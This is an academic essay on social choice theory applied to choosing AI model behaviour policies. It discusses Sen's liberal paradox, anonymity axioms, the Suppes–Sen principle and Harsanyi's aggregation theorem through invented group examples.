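Sen argues against Pareto indifference with an example in which a poor person has a welfare of 40 and a rich person has a welfare of 100. Giving some of the rich person's food to the poor person raises the poor person's welfare to 70 and lowers the rich person's to 80. In another alternative, the poor person is a sadist who gets no food, but the government lets him torture the rich person, and their welfare levels are again 70 and 80. Pareto indifference implies that the torture is exactly as good as the food transfer, so if the transfer is an improvement, the torture is too.

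*In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) mainly replies that the example assumes things that are almost certainly false. Torture can't replace decent nutrition, and losing some food is not as bad as being tortured. A government also couldn't sensibly allow one named person to torture another. It would have to change the law more widely, with disastrous effects on other people.

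The last part of this reply applies particularly well to AI systems, because an assistant can't tell apart the people who send it the same request. A policy that helps one harmless busybody look into person 7's life also helps stalkers. But a group that relies on the multi-profile theorem can't easily dismiss the example as unrealistic, because the theorem's proof depends on considering every combination of facts and utilities, however unlikely. That objection works better for a group that relies on the single-profile theorem and has no such pair of policies on its list.

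A more realistic pair can involve privacy. Suppose two policies differ only in that one secretly lets a stranger read person 7's conversations. Person 7 never finds out, and the stranger does nothing with the information. Blackorby and colleagues are attracted to the view that a person whose experiences are the same in two alternatives is equally well off in both. On that view, the two policies are equally good for person 7, and if the stranger enjoys the reading, the policy that allows it is better overall. A welfarist who finds this unacceptable can say that the intrusion makes person 7's life worse even though person 7 never notices it. Blackorby and colleagues allow this, since welfarism does not require their view about experience.

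### The liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even minimal individual rights can conflict with weak Pareto. An invented example shows how this could happen with an AI assistant. Clara and David share one that comments on their writing. It can be blunt, but the provider allows this for only one of them. There are three policies:

- C: blunt with Clara and gentle with David;
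- D: blunt with David and gentle with Clara;
- N: gentle with both.

Clara dislikes blunt comments but would rather receive them herself than have them discourage David, so she ranks the policies N, C, D. David likes blunt comments but thinks Clara needs them more, so he ranks the policies C, D, N.

C and N differ only in how the assistant talks to Clara, and D and N differ only in how it talks to David. If each has the final say over how they are spoken to, Clara's preference for N over C rules out C, and David's preference for D over N rules out N. But both prefer C to D, so weak Pareto rules out D, and no policy is left.

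Sen's theorem is that no method can always find an acceptable choice if it must satisfy weak Pareto and let at least two people each decide between one pair of alternatives that concerns only them. It does not use Arrow's independence condition, and it applies even if the group only wants to choose a policy and doesn't need a transitive ranking. People may also see the same option differently. For example, Clara might see the blunt comments as unkindness and David might see them as honesty. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can still arise when people are allowed to describe the options in their own terms.

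Like Arrow's theorem, this result covers every possible profile. A group with one actual profile has the problem only if its members' preferences follow this kind of pattern. For example, if Clara and David each cared only about the comments they received, both would be content with D.

The conflict is also less serious if people may give up their rights. If each chose their own setting, Clara would turn the blunt comments off, David would turn them on, and the result would be D. They could instead agree on C, with Clara accepting blunt comments if David goes without them. Such an agreement is very different from a developer imposing C on the grounds that both rank it above D.

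### Mishra's application to AI training

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its example, two raters rank three possible statements by a model: that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that it has a complicated agenda that fits neither description. Rater A ranks "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. Rater B ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last.

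These rankings don't produce the paradox. If A decides between "fascist" and "complicated", and B decides between "complicated" and "not fascist", the model can output "not fascist" without violating either right or weak Pareto. The paradox would arise if B instead ranked the statements in the order "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated", because both raters would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist".

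More fundamentally, the example falls outside Sen's rights, which cover private matters such as the colour of one's own walls. What a model tells millions of people about a political party is not a private matter for one rater. The theorem applies more naturally to how a system treats each user, including what it remembers about her and how it speaks to her.

Mishra concludes that universal alignment through this kind of training is impossible, and that any such system will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem shows only that no method can guarantee both weak Pareto and two people's rights for all possible preferences. A method could still satisfy everyone in a particular group, so the theorem doesn't support Mishra's conclusion. Mishra also recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for specific groups of users, which are sensible ideas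 whether or not universal alignment is possible.

### Conditional rights and fair claims

Blackorby and colleagues reply to Sen that rights should depend on the profile. We usually justify a right over a private choice partly on the grounds that the choice affects the right's holder much more than anyone else. If the way the assistant talks to David badly affects Clara, that justification weakens, and David's right may not apply. They argue that the paradox disappears once we accept that rights depend on the profile.

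This suits a group that has only one profile, since the group can assign rights after looking at its members' actual preferences. But this approach makes a right least secure when other people most want to interfere. Persons 1 to 4 gain a lot from P, and part of that gain may come from digging into person 7's private affairs. A right that gives way whenever such gains are large enough would not protect person 7 when they needed it. Leaving meddlesome preferences out of the utilities would avoid this, but welfare levels alone can't show which preferences are meddlesome.

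*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) instead treats alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. Gabriel and Keeling argue that aiming for an AI system that follows human intentions, or that is helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when the system affects many parties, and that the usual justifications for these aims are of the wrong kind. They hold that AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes and meet a standard of public justification.

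In the seven-person example, this means that before adding up utilities, the group would ask whether persons 1 to 4 have any claim to use the assistant against person 7. If they don't, the group could rewrite P to answer nearly every request except those about other people's private affairs, and then compare the new policy with R and Q. That would remove the part of P that person 7 has the strongest reason to reject. As with negotiated standards, the group would still need an aggregation rule for any remaining disagreement.

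Rights and welfare-based rules can also be combined more formally. Nebel points out that his results don't require a policy's value for a person to be a number. That value could include which of her rights the policy respects. The group could therefore record person 7's utility under each policy and whether the assistant protects person 7's privacy. It would then have to decide whether any gain to the other six could outweigh a loss of that protection.

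## What does anonymity require when no other profile is available?

A group can judge policies by welfare alone and still count one person's welfare twice. Anonymity should prevent this, but its usual form compares two profiles. Let F be the group's method, which turns a list of seven utility functions into a ranking of the policies. Multi-profile anonymity requires that

F(U₁, U₂, …, U₇) = F(U₇, U₂, …, U₁),

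and the same for every other way of rearranging the seven functions. The left-hand side is the actual ranking. The right-hand side is the ranking the method would give if persons 1 and 7 had each other's utilities.

With one fixed profile, the right-hand side is undefined, because the group has a ranking only for the actual list of functions. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) concludes that, strictly speaking, a symmetry requirement cannot be stated in single-profile terms.

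Pareto indifference turns the group's ranking of policies into a ranking of utility lists. The group might then try to require symmetry, so that a list ties with any rearrangement of itself. Mongin rejects this because the function that ranks the lists is derived from the profile and Pareto indifference. A condition on that function is therefore not an independent axiom, and the function would be symmetric only by chance.

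He also rejects rescaling people's utilities until everyone has the same weight. If person 1's welfare counts double, doubling person 1's numbers reduces the weight to 1, but the ranking of the policies doesn't change. Rescaling needs an axiom about how the ranking changes when the numbers change, and such an axiom again requires more than one profile.

### Adding the exchanged profiles

Mongin considers a middle way, based on Kevin Roberts's work. The group starts from its actual profile and adds every profile that results from exchanging people's utility functions. In the seven-person example this gives only 105 profiles, because persons 1 to 4 have the same utility function and persons 5 and 6 share another. Anonymity can then be applied, because there are profiles to compare. But the proofs need further profiles, and Mongin admits that the resulting collection will look less natural than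 the set of all profiles.

d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, work out a related approach. They keep everyone's preferences fixed, including preferences between lotteries, and vary only the utility numbers that represent them. Each person's numbers can start from any zero and use any unit. The method must rank pairs of alternatives with the same utility lists in the same way, whichever numbers produced the lists. The alternatives must also be varied enough to yield any three utility lists under some choice of numbers.

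These conditions give a single ranking of all possible utility lists, so anonymity can require each list to tie with its rearrangements. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that if the ranking also favours any change that helps someone and harms nobody, and satisfies a standard independence condition for lotteries, it must rank lists by the unweighted sum of utilities.

The seven people do not meet the variety condition, because Persons 1 and 2 have identical preferences. Whatever utility numbers represent those preferences, no switch between policies, or between lotteries over policies, can produce a utility list in which one of them gains and the other loses.

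Blackorby and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty for any approach that uses several profiles. If an alternative is a complete history of the world, it already includes how well off everyone is. Person 7's utility of 0 is then part of P, and a profile in which person 7 gets 9 from P describes a different history under the same label. A theorist who uses several profiles therefore has to treat alternatives as labels whose contents can change.

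A behaviour policy leaves open what people ask and what they do with the answers, so we can imagine the same policy in a world where nobody is curious about person 7. The objection is stronger if P means everything that will happen when these seven people deploy the permissive policy. A group that chooses once has good reason to rank policies understood this way, because its members will live with those consequences.

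### Exchanging people between two alternatives

Blackorby and colleagues keep the single profile and exchange people between two alternatives. In their model, each alternative x has a list of utilities, U₁(x) to Uₙ(x), and a list of facts about individuals, K₁(x) to Kₙ(x), such as whether each person works hard. It also has some facts about society as a whole, K₀(x), such as whether there is freedom of speech. Let ρ be a rule that assigns to each person i a person j, using everybody exactly once. Single-profile anonymity is the following condition:

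if K₀(y) = K₀(x), and Uᵢ(y) = Uⱼ(x) and Kᵢ(y) = Kⱼ(x) for every person i, where j = ρ(i), then x and y are equally good.

In words, two alternatives are equally good if they differ only in that people have changed places, each taking on both the utility and the circumstances of the person they replace.

The second requirement allows for reasons other than welfare. Suppose a group counts person 1's welfare double because person 1 works hard under every policy. An axiom that exchanged only the utilities would forbid this, even though the group would do the same for anyone who worked as hard. If the axiom exchanges effort along with utility, the group can still count a hard worker's welfare double. The axiom then rules out only the claim that someone deserves special treatment for being that particular person.

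In their companion paper on many profiles, Blackorby and colleagues exchange utilities and personal facts together for the same reason. This works only if the same facts are possible for everybody. In their example, person 1 can be fat or thin, but person 2 is thin in every profile. Exchanging the two could require a profile in which person 2 is fat, and no such profile exists. The paper also mentions another axiom, which compares alternatives within each profile separately. The single-profile axiom applies this idea to the only profile there is.

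### Two people, three alternatives

The axiom has no effect if nobody has changed places. Blackorby and colleagues show this with two people and two alternatives, x and y, then add a third alternative, z.

| Alternative | Person 1's utility | Person 1's effort | Person 2's utility | Person 2's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | hardworking | 0 | not hardworking |
| y | 0 | hardworking | 1 | not hardworking |
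| z | 0 | not hardworking | 1 | hardworking |

Between x and y, the two people exchange utilities but not effort, so single-profile anonymity does not apply. Pareto indifference does not apply either, because each person's utility changes. If only x and y are considered, a group may therefore rank x above y, and so rank the utility list (1, 0) above (0, 1).

Adding z removes this freedom. The two people swap both utility and effort between x and z, so single-profile anonymity makes x and z equally good. Everyone is exactly as well off under z as under y, so Pareto indifference makes z and y equally good. By transitivity, x and y are equally good, so the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) must tie.

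Someone who thinks that hard work deserves a reward can accept the first step, because the hardworking person does well in both x and z, but should dispute the second. The hardworking person does well in z and the other person does well in y, yet Pareto indifference treats them as equally good alternatives. So it is Pareto indifference that excludes effort from the ranking, and anonymity then removes any remaining preference for one person over another.

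### The richness condition and the proof

The general theorem assumes a richness condition, which supplies alternatives like z. Whenever a utility list u and a rearrangement of it, uρ, both occur among the alternatives, the condition requires that some pair of alternatives has these two lists, the same facts about society, and personal facts rearranged in the same way as the utilities.

Blackorby and colleagues prove that, if richness holds, a group's ranking of alternatives satisfies Pareto indifference and single-profile anonymity if and only if it matches an anonymous ranking of the alternatives' utility lists.

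1. By the single-profile welfarism theorem, Pareto indifference means that the group ranks alternatives by their utility lists.
2. Let u and uρ be two lists that occur, one a rearrangement of the other. By richness, there are alternatives x and y with these lists and with people's circumstances rearranged to match.
3. By single-profile anonymity, x and y are equally good, so u and uρ tie. Every alternative with the first list therefore ties with every alternative with the second.

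In the other direction, suppose the group uses an anonymous ranking of utility lists. Two alternatives with the same list then tie, so Pareto indifference holds. If two alternatives differ only in that people have changed places, one list is a rearrangement of the other, so they tie as well. This half of the proof does not need richness.

Richness is slightly stronger than the proof requires. Taken literally, it also covers exchanges between people with equal utilities, such as persons 1 and 2 under P. If their circumstances differ, it requires another policy with the same utilities but with their circumstances exchanged. The theorem holds without that policy, because a utility list always ties with itself.

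The condition also describes which alternatives exist and makes no ethical claim, so a group cannot adopt it as a principle, as it can Pareto indifference. Instead, the group has to check whether its list of policies satisfies the condition. Blackorby and colleagues present their result as a first step towards a single-profile theory, and suggest looking for single-profile versions of other familiar conditions.

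### Exchanging persons 4 and 7

In the seven-person example, the utilities add up to 44 for P, 34 for R and 30 for Q. Rearranging a list of utilities does not change its sum, so none of the three lists is a rearrangement of another. Single-profile anonymity therefore does not restrict how the group ranks the three policies. The group could count person 1's welfare double or copy person 7's ranking without violating the axiom.

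Under two further policies, M and L, persons 4 and 7 exchange the utilities they have under P. Suppose that person 7 gets nothing from P because other people use the assistant to look into person 7's private affairs, and that this is the only personal circumstance the group records. Under M, persons 4 and 7 exchange this circumstance too, so people look into person 4's affairs instead. Under L, people still look into person 7's affairs, but the assistant helps person 7 so much in other ways that person 7's utility is 9, while it serves person 4 very badly.

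| Policy | Persons 1 to 3, each | Person 4 | Persons 5 and 6, each | Person 7 | Whose affairs others look into |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 | Person 7's |
| M | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 | Person 4's |
| L | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 | Person 7's |

If the group compares only P and L, it may prefer L because it thinks people whose privacy suffers should receive something in return. Single-profile anonymity allows this preference. If M is also available, P ties with M by anonymity and M ties with L by Pareto indifference, so P ties with L and the group has to give up its preference for L.

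M excludes only rankings that favour person 4 over person 7 or the reverse. Each of persons 1 to 3 is as well off under P as under M, so a group that copied person 1's ranking would treat the two policies as equally good, as the axiom requires. So would a group that counted person 1 double and everyone else once. To exclude every unequal set of weights from a weighted sum, the group would need six mirrored versions of P, each exchanging person 7 with a different member.

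### The Suppes–Sen principle

Anonymity by itself only produces ties, but the Suppes–Sen grading principle combines it with the Pareto idea to produce strict rankings. The principle is named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen and goes back to *Some formal models of grading principles*. It ranks one utility list above another if some rearrangement of the first gives nobody less than the second and gives somebody more. To check this, we sort both lists from lowest to highest and compare them place by place.

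Suppose a policy S is worth 4 to person 5, 6 to person 7 and 5 to everyone else. Person 5 prefers Q, which is worth 5 to them, so neither policy is better for everyone. From lowest to highest, the utilities are 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 for S and 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 for Q. S is at least as high in every place and higher in most, so S is better by the Suppes–Sen principle.

The argument uses a mirrored version of Q in which persons 5 and 7 have swapped places. This version is as good as Q by anonymity, and S is better than it for five people and worse for nobody. A group that accepts the principle can apply it directly to the lists, but one that accepts only single-profile anonymity and the Pareto conditions can take these steps only if the mirrored version is among its alternatives. The richness condition does not guarantee this, because it covers only utility lists that already occur.

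The Suppes–Sen principle does not rank any of P, R and Q above another. P has the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, so it neither dominates the others nor is dominated by them. R has a lower minimum than Q but is higher in every other place. The utilitarian rule and leximin both follow the principle, as does the Nash rule if all utilities are positive, yet each rule chooses a different policy. Treating people alike therefore does not settle how much the group should care about inequality.

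All these comparisons assume that the group can compare welfare levels between people. If person 7's numbers were all 10 points higher, M's list would no longer be a rearrangement of P's, and single-profile anonymity would not apply to M and P.

### Can designers build mirrored policies?

A designer can mirror a policy on paper by swapping the names of persons 4 and 7 wherever they occur in the prompts and responses, so that the assistant treats each as it would have treated the other. This works for anything the assistant controls, such as which conversations it stores, whose requests it refuses and whom it speaks to bluntly.

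The recipe changes nothing when applied to P. P answers nearly every request, whoever sends it and whomever it concerns, so exchanging two names gives back the same policy. Person 7 does badly under P because other people are curious about them, and the policy does not create that curiosity. If person 7 is a local politician and nobody is interested in person 4, even a policy written to protect person 7 and reveal everything about person 4 would not produce the utilities of M, because person 4 would be almost as well off as before.

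Designers also cannot exchange two people's jobs, health, age or past. If the group counts such facts as relevant personal information, hardly any pair of real policies will meet the conditions of single-profile anonymity. Leaving some of these facts out makes the axiom apply to more pairs, but also makes it more demanding. If the group records no personal facts, any two policies must tie when one's utilities are a rearrangement of the other's, as with P and L. So the group must decide which facts matter before it can know what the axiom requires.

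Even if a designer could build M, nobody would deploy it, because it singles out person 4 for intrusion. M should arguably still count towards richness, since a ranking can include alternatives that nobody will choose, and Arrow's individuals rank all conceivable social states. M also helps test whether tolerance of P depends on who the victim is. It does if persons 1 to 6 accept P but would be outraged by M.

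The objection to using M is that somebody has to supply its utilities. For person 4 to get 0 for the same reason as person 7, we have to imagine that person 4 attracts the same curiosity and perhaps has the same job and secrets. The more of person 7's life we transfer to person 4, the more M resembles a profile in which the two have swapped preferences, which is what the single-profile approach was meant to avoid. M still differs from such a profile because it is a separate alternative, and imagining it does not change anyone's welfare under P.

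Imagined policies are therefore a reasonable way to test whether a ranking treats people alike, as long as the group states what it has imagined. They should not enter the vote, because the Borda count and scaling from 0 to 1 both depend on which policies are on the shortlist, and adding an imagined policy could change which real policy wins.

### Anonymous votes and anonymous welfare rankings

Majority voting satisfies multi-profile anonymity because its result depends only on how many people prefer each option, but this does not make it an anonymous ranking of welfare. In an invented example, three people choose between x and y, and a third alternative, z, becomes relevant later.

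| Alternative | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Persons 2 and 3 prefer y, so y beats x by two votes to one. But both alternatives give one person a utility of 3, another 2 and another 1. If the people's circumstances move with their utilities, or the group considers no circumstances relevant, single-profile anonymity makes x and y equally good. Majority voting passes the multi-profile test, because y would still win if the three people exchanged rankings, but it fails the single-profile test, because it ranks one arrangement of the same utilities above another.

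*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) studies a condition that helps to explain the difference. Permutation invariance requires that if one alternative is at least as good as another, it remains so when we rearrange the people in both in the same way. Majority voting satisfies this condition because the rearrangement changes who votes for each alternative but not how many do.

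The rearrangement of people that turns x into y also turns y into z and z into x. Since y beats x, permutation invariance implies that z beats y and x beats z, and majority voting produces this cycle. A complete and transitive ranking cannot contain a cycle, so one that satisfies permutation invariance must rank x, y and z as equally good. Majority voting can treat people alike and still rank y above x only because it is not transitive.

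We can also see this by moving from x to y in two steps. First, persons 1 and 2 swap utilities, which gives (2, 3, 1). Then persons 1 and 3 swap utilities, which gives y = (1, 3, 2). Each step helps one person, hurts another and leaves the third unaffected, so each step is a tie in a majority vote. But y beats x when people vote on the two directly.

The group's information determines which kind of anonymity it can use. If the group has only rankings, it cannot know that y rearranges x's utilities among its members, and a vote is a sensible way to decide. If it can compare welfare levels, it may still choose between x and y by vote, since it needs one policy and a vote gives everyone the same influence, but it should not claim that y is better for the group as a whole.

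Very different voting rules can also satisfy anonymity. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, considers a dispute about whether a rescuer should save a larger group of people or may choose a smaller one. Derek Parfit argued that giving everyone equal weight means saving the larger number. John Taurek thought that a policy of always saving the larger number did not show equal concern for each person. Muñoz compares Parfit's view to majority rule and Taurek's to a unanimity rule, both of which are anonymous. Under the unanimity rule, one option ranks above another only if everybody prefers it.

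Majority rule also satisfies positive responsiveness, the condition in May's theorem that lets one person's change of mind break a tie. Muñoz argues that equality does not require this condition. If he is right, a group that demands unanimity before replacing its assistant treats its members as equally as one that decides by simple majority, and the choice between the two rules must be justified on grounds other than equality.

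### Objections and later work

One objection is that anonymity lets many small effects outweigh a large one. Francis (2021), in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, discusses an example of Parfit's with a hundred people. In the first alternative, person 1 is at level 1, person 2 at level 2, and so on up to 100. In the second, person 1 is at level 100 and everyone else is one level lower than in the first. Both alternatives contain the same levels, so anonymity makes them equally good. One might think the second is better, because choosing the first deprives person 1 of 99 levels and gives each of the others only one. A majority vote would choose the first by 99 votes to one.

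Francis replies that a weaker principle, that exchanging the levels of two people makes no difference, has the same result. If person 1 changes places with person 2, then with person 3, and so on, person 1 gains one level each time and someone else loses one. After 99 exchanges we have the second alternative. If every exchange is neutral and the ranking is transitive, the whole change is neutral too. The reply assumes that all the intermediate alternatives are available for comparison, and a group with a short list of policies will not have them. Such a group could accept the pairwise principle and still reject anonymity for larger rearrangements.

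Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, argues that a ranking based entirely on individuals' gains and losses between two outcomes still satisfies anonymity. This addresses the objection that anonymity wrongly ignores who gains and who loses. When we move from x to y in the example, person 1 loses two points and the other two people gain one each, so the changes cancel out. They also cancel out if a point counts for more at lower levels, because whenever one person leaves a level, another moves to it.

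Anonymity can also conflict with the Pareto conditions if the group is infinite, as it might be if it included all future people. Suppose every even-numbered person has utility 1 and everyone else has 0. If person 2 drops to 0, one person is worse off and nobody is better off, so the new alternative is worse by the strong Pareto principle. But infinitely many people remain at each level, so we can get the new alternative from the old one by rearranging people, and anonymity makes the two equally good.

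Goodman and Lederman therefore replace anonymity with the weaker condition of permutation invariance and accept that some pairs of alternatives will have no ranking. This conflict does not arise in a finite group such as the seven people.

A policy might also affect who comes to exist. Francis argues that anonymity should apply here too. The main premise is that it is better if a better-off person comes to exist than if a different, worse-off person does. Together with transitivity, this implies that two populations with the same welfare levels are equally good, whoever the people are. A group cannot use this argument to justify ignoring members who stop using its assistant, because they still exist and the policy may still affect their welfare.

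### Anonymity and privacy

In everyday use, anonymity means that nobody can find out who said or did something. In social choice theory, however, even a public show of hands is anonymous if every hand counts the same. A secret ballot in which the chair has two votes is not anonymous in this sense. A developer can also remove all names from a set of comparisons and still give some people more weight than others.

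Single-profile anonymity may require the group to collect more personal information than an anonymous vote would. To check whether P and M differ only in who occupies which position, someone has to know how well off each person is under both policies and whose private affairs others look into. If the seven people submit only unsigned rankings, they can vote anonymously, but they cannot tell whether one policy mirrors another.

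## Should the policy maximise a weighted sum, and who sets the weights?

Anonymity allows several ways to combine the group members' utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued for adding them up, starting from how people rank risky prospects.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A lottery assigns a probability to each policy, such as 20% to P and 80% to Q. According to expected utility theory, anyone whose ranking of lotteries is consistent in certain ways ranks them by average utility. One of these consistency conditions is that if two lotteries are equally good, a coin toss between them is just as good as either.

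Economists call utilities of this kind von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and they reflect attitudes to risk. In the seven-person example, person 1's utilities for P, R and Q are 9, 5 and 4. If these are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, person 1 is indifferent between R for certain and the lottery just described, because 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem's three premises.

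- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
- The group's ranking of lotteries obeys it too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for the group, and it is better for the group if it is also better for somebody.

Harsanyi's conclusion is that the group's utility for any policy x has the form

U(x) = a₁U₁(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x) + b,

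where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and b is a constant. If we replace the third premise with Pareto indifference, the formula still holds but some weights may be zero or negative.

The proof uses the fact that two lotteries must tie if they give everyone the same expected utilities. The group's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on its members' expected utilities. For a coin toss between two policies, each member's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two policies, and the group's utility is likewise the average of its utilities for them. The same reasoning works for all other probabilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

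For example, suppose a group of two assigns a utility of 0 to the list (0, 0), 20 to (10, 0) and 10 to (0, 10). A coin toss between the last two averages (5, 5), which must be worth 15. A coin toss between (0, 0) and (10, 10) also averages (5, 5), so (10, 10) must be worth 30. The group is adding up utilities, with a weight of 2 for person 1 and 1 for person 2.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and later authors published various new proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto condition still lead to a rule that is close to a weighted sum.

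### Why the theorem suits behaviour policies

The theorem needs lotteries over the alternatives, and behaviour policies are easy to mix. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) assumes that a system can pick one of several policies at random at the start and follow it from then on. Each person's expected utility is then the probability-weighted average of their utilities from those policies.

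Mixing also makes weighted sums useful for finding policies. Suppose a shortlist has three policies, which give two people utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The (4, 4) policy is Pareto optimal on this list, but no weights would select it, because one of the other two always has a higher weighted sum. Once the group can toss a coin between the other two, (4, 4) is no longer Pareto optimal, since the toss gives each person 5 on average.

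Critch and Russell prove that if a system can mix policies freely, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the stakeholders' expected utilities. The combinations of expected utilities that the system can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides. A Pareto optimal policy is on the shape's outer edge, where every point is the furthest in some direction, and the weights describe that direction.

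This result restricts the group much less than Harsanyi's. If the group used leximin to choose among all possible mixtures, its choice would also maximise some weighted sum, and the group could work out the weights afterwards. Harsanyi's premises require the group to use the same weights in every comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite his theorem to justify comparing AI models by weighted sums, and they take the weights as given.

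Applying Harsanyi's theorem to AI training data requires a further assumption. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to justify adding up users' utilities in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but acknowledges that its utilities are for outcomes that are certain, whereas Harsanyi's are for lotteries. A user's choice between two responses doesn't directly show which risks she would take to get the better one.

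### Choosing the weights

The theorem does not determine the weights, and in the seven-person example each policy wins under some of them.

| Weights | P | R | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts once | 44 | 34 | 30 | P |
| Persons 5 and 6 count four times | 68 | 70 | 60 | R |
| Person 7 counts five times | 44 | 42 | 46 | Q |

Counting person 7 five times has the same effect as multiplying their utilities by five. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi therefore established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. We can always turn a weighted sum into an unweighted one by rescaling people's utilities, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the group has fixed a common scale.

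*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on features of an outcome, scales each list to length 1, and averages the lists. The paper notes that this method requires a common scale, and that one could instead make each person's weights add up to 1.

The choice between these scales can affect who gets a heart. In an invented example, one stakeholder cares only about urgency and another cares equally about urgency and expected survival. Scaling each person's weights to length 1 gives average weights of 0.85 for urgency and 0.35 for survival. Making each person's weights add up to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose one patient is 1 unit more urgent and another has 2.7 units better expected survival. The first method gives the heart to the patient with better expected survival,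 and the second gives it to the more urgent patient.

Even with a common scale, there are several ways to set the weights. If the seven people are delegates and person 7 represents five times as many people as each of the others, weighting by population selects Q. The weights could also be set by bargaining, which would probably favour people who can manage without the assistant, since they lose least if talks fail.

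Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which Greaves also describes. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society and therefore values each policy at the average of everyone's utilities. This is a good reason to start from equal weights, but the observer still needs a common scale to compare being person 1 with being person 7.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats population weighting, equal weighting and maximising the welfare of the worst-off as different moral priorities. It suggests that predictive accuracy alone isn't enough, and that high-stakes uses may require participation by the people affected or a justification from institutions. At the least, the group should agree on the scale and the weights before anyone calculates which policy scores highest. A developer who sets them privately after seeing the utilities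 can choose any of the three policies and still claim to have maximised welfare.

### Unequal weights and exchanged people

Anonymity can require equal weights if the alternatives include ones in which people exchange personal circumstances. Suppose x gives two people utilities of (1, 0), y gives them (0, 1), and their weights are 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 2 for x and 1 for y, so x is better. But if the two people also exchange personal circumstances between x and y, single-profile anonymity requires x and y to tie, which is possible only if the weights are equal.

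The group can keep its unequal weights if its members' circumstances stay the same, unless a third alternative links x and y, as z did in the earlier example about effort. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* also derives equal weights from axioms, with a proof that uses alternatives outside the original menu.

This argument assumes that the two people's utilities are already comparable, so anonymity can't show whether the units are right.

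### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, which is a view about the sum of people's well-being. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent how someone ranks lotteries and may not be proportional to how well that person's life goes.

Suppose each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Each person would be indifferent between a certain well-being of 25 and a 50% chance of 100, with 0 otherwise. For two people, Harsanyi's formula with equal weights makes well-being levels of (100, 0) and (25, 25) equally good, since the square roots add up to 10 in both cases. But the first has twice as much total well-being, so a utilitarian would prefer it.

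Greaves replies that the word "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but their use of the word didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi gave a vague term a precise meaning rather than overlooking one it already had, so she considers the dispute merely semantic.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend Harsanyi differently. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies his premises. It then follows from his theorem that outcomes are ranked by a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum. Their assumption excludes the square-root example, because a utilitarian prefers both (100, 0) and (0, 100) to (25, 25), and no weights on the square roots give both preferences.

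The objection matters less for choosing a policy than for describing the choice. A group that accepts Harsanyi's premises has a reason to maximise a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whatever it calls them. But it can't simply treat ratings from 0 to 10 as these utilities. It would have to ask, for example, whether person 1 really is indifferent between R and a gamble with a 20% chance of P and an 80% chance of Q.

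### The fairness objection

Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. If x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) are equally good, expected utility theory implies that a coin toss between them is as good as x for certain. But the toss seems fairer, because it gives person 2 a chance. Greaves lists Diamond among the critics who question whether a ranking of what is better overall should obey expected utility theory.

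One reply is that the toss still ends in x or y, and the loser gets nothing. If losing a fair toss is less bad than losing by decree, the utilities should include the difference. The theorem then still holds, but the group has to measure how much a fair procedure matters to each person. Another reply is that if a group prefers the toss to either result, it will want to toss again as soon as the coin lands.

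An assistant could instead alternate between x and y over thousands of requests, so that each person ends up with about 0.5. But with equal weights, (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) have the same sum, so people who care about equality will still object to maximising it.

These critics have to give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the group applies leximin to the final results. Somebody gets 0 however the coin lands, so the group prefers a policy that gives both people 0.4 for certain. Both people would rather have the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each, so the group violates the Pareto condition. It can defend this on the grounds that anyone who knew how the coin would land, and cared about the worst-off, would choose (0.4, 0.4). Greaves cites Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who argue against the Pareto condition by asking what we would decide with full information.

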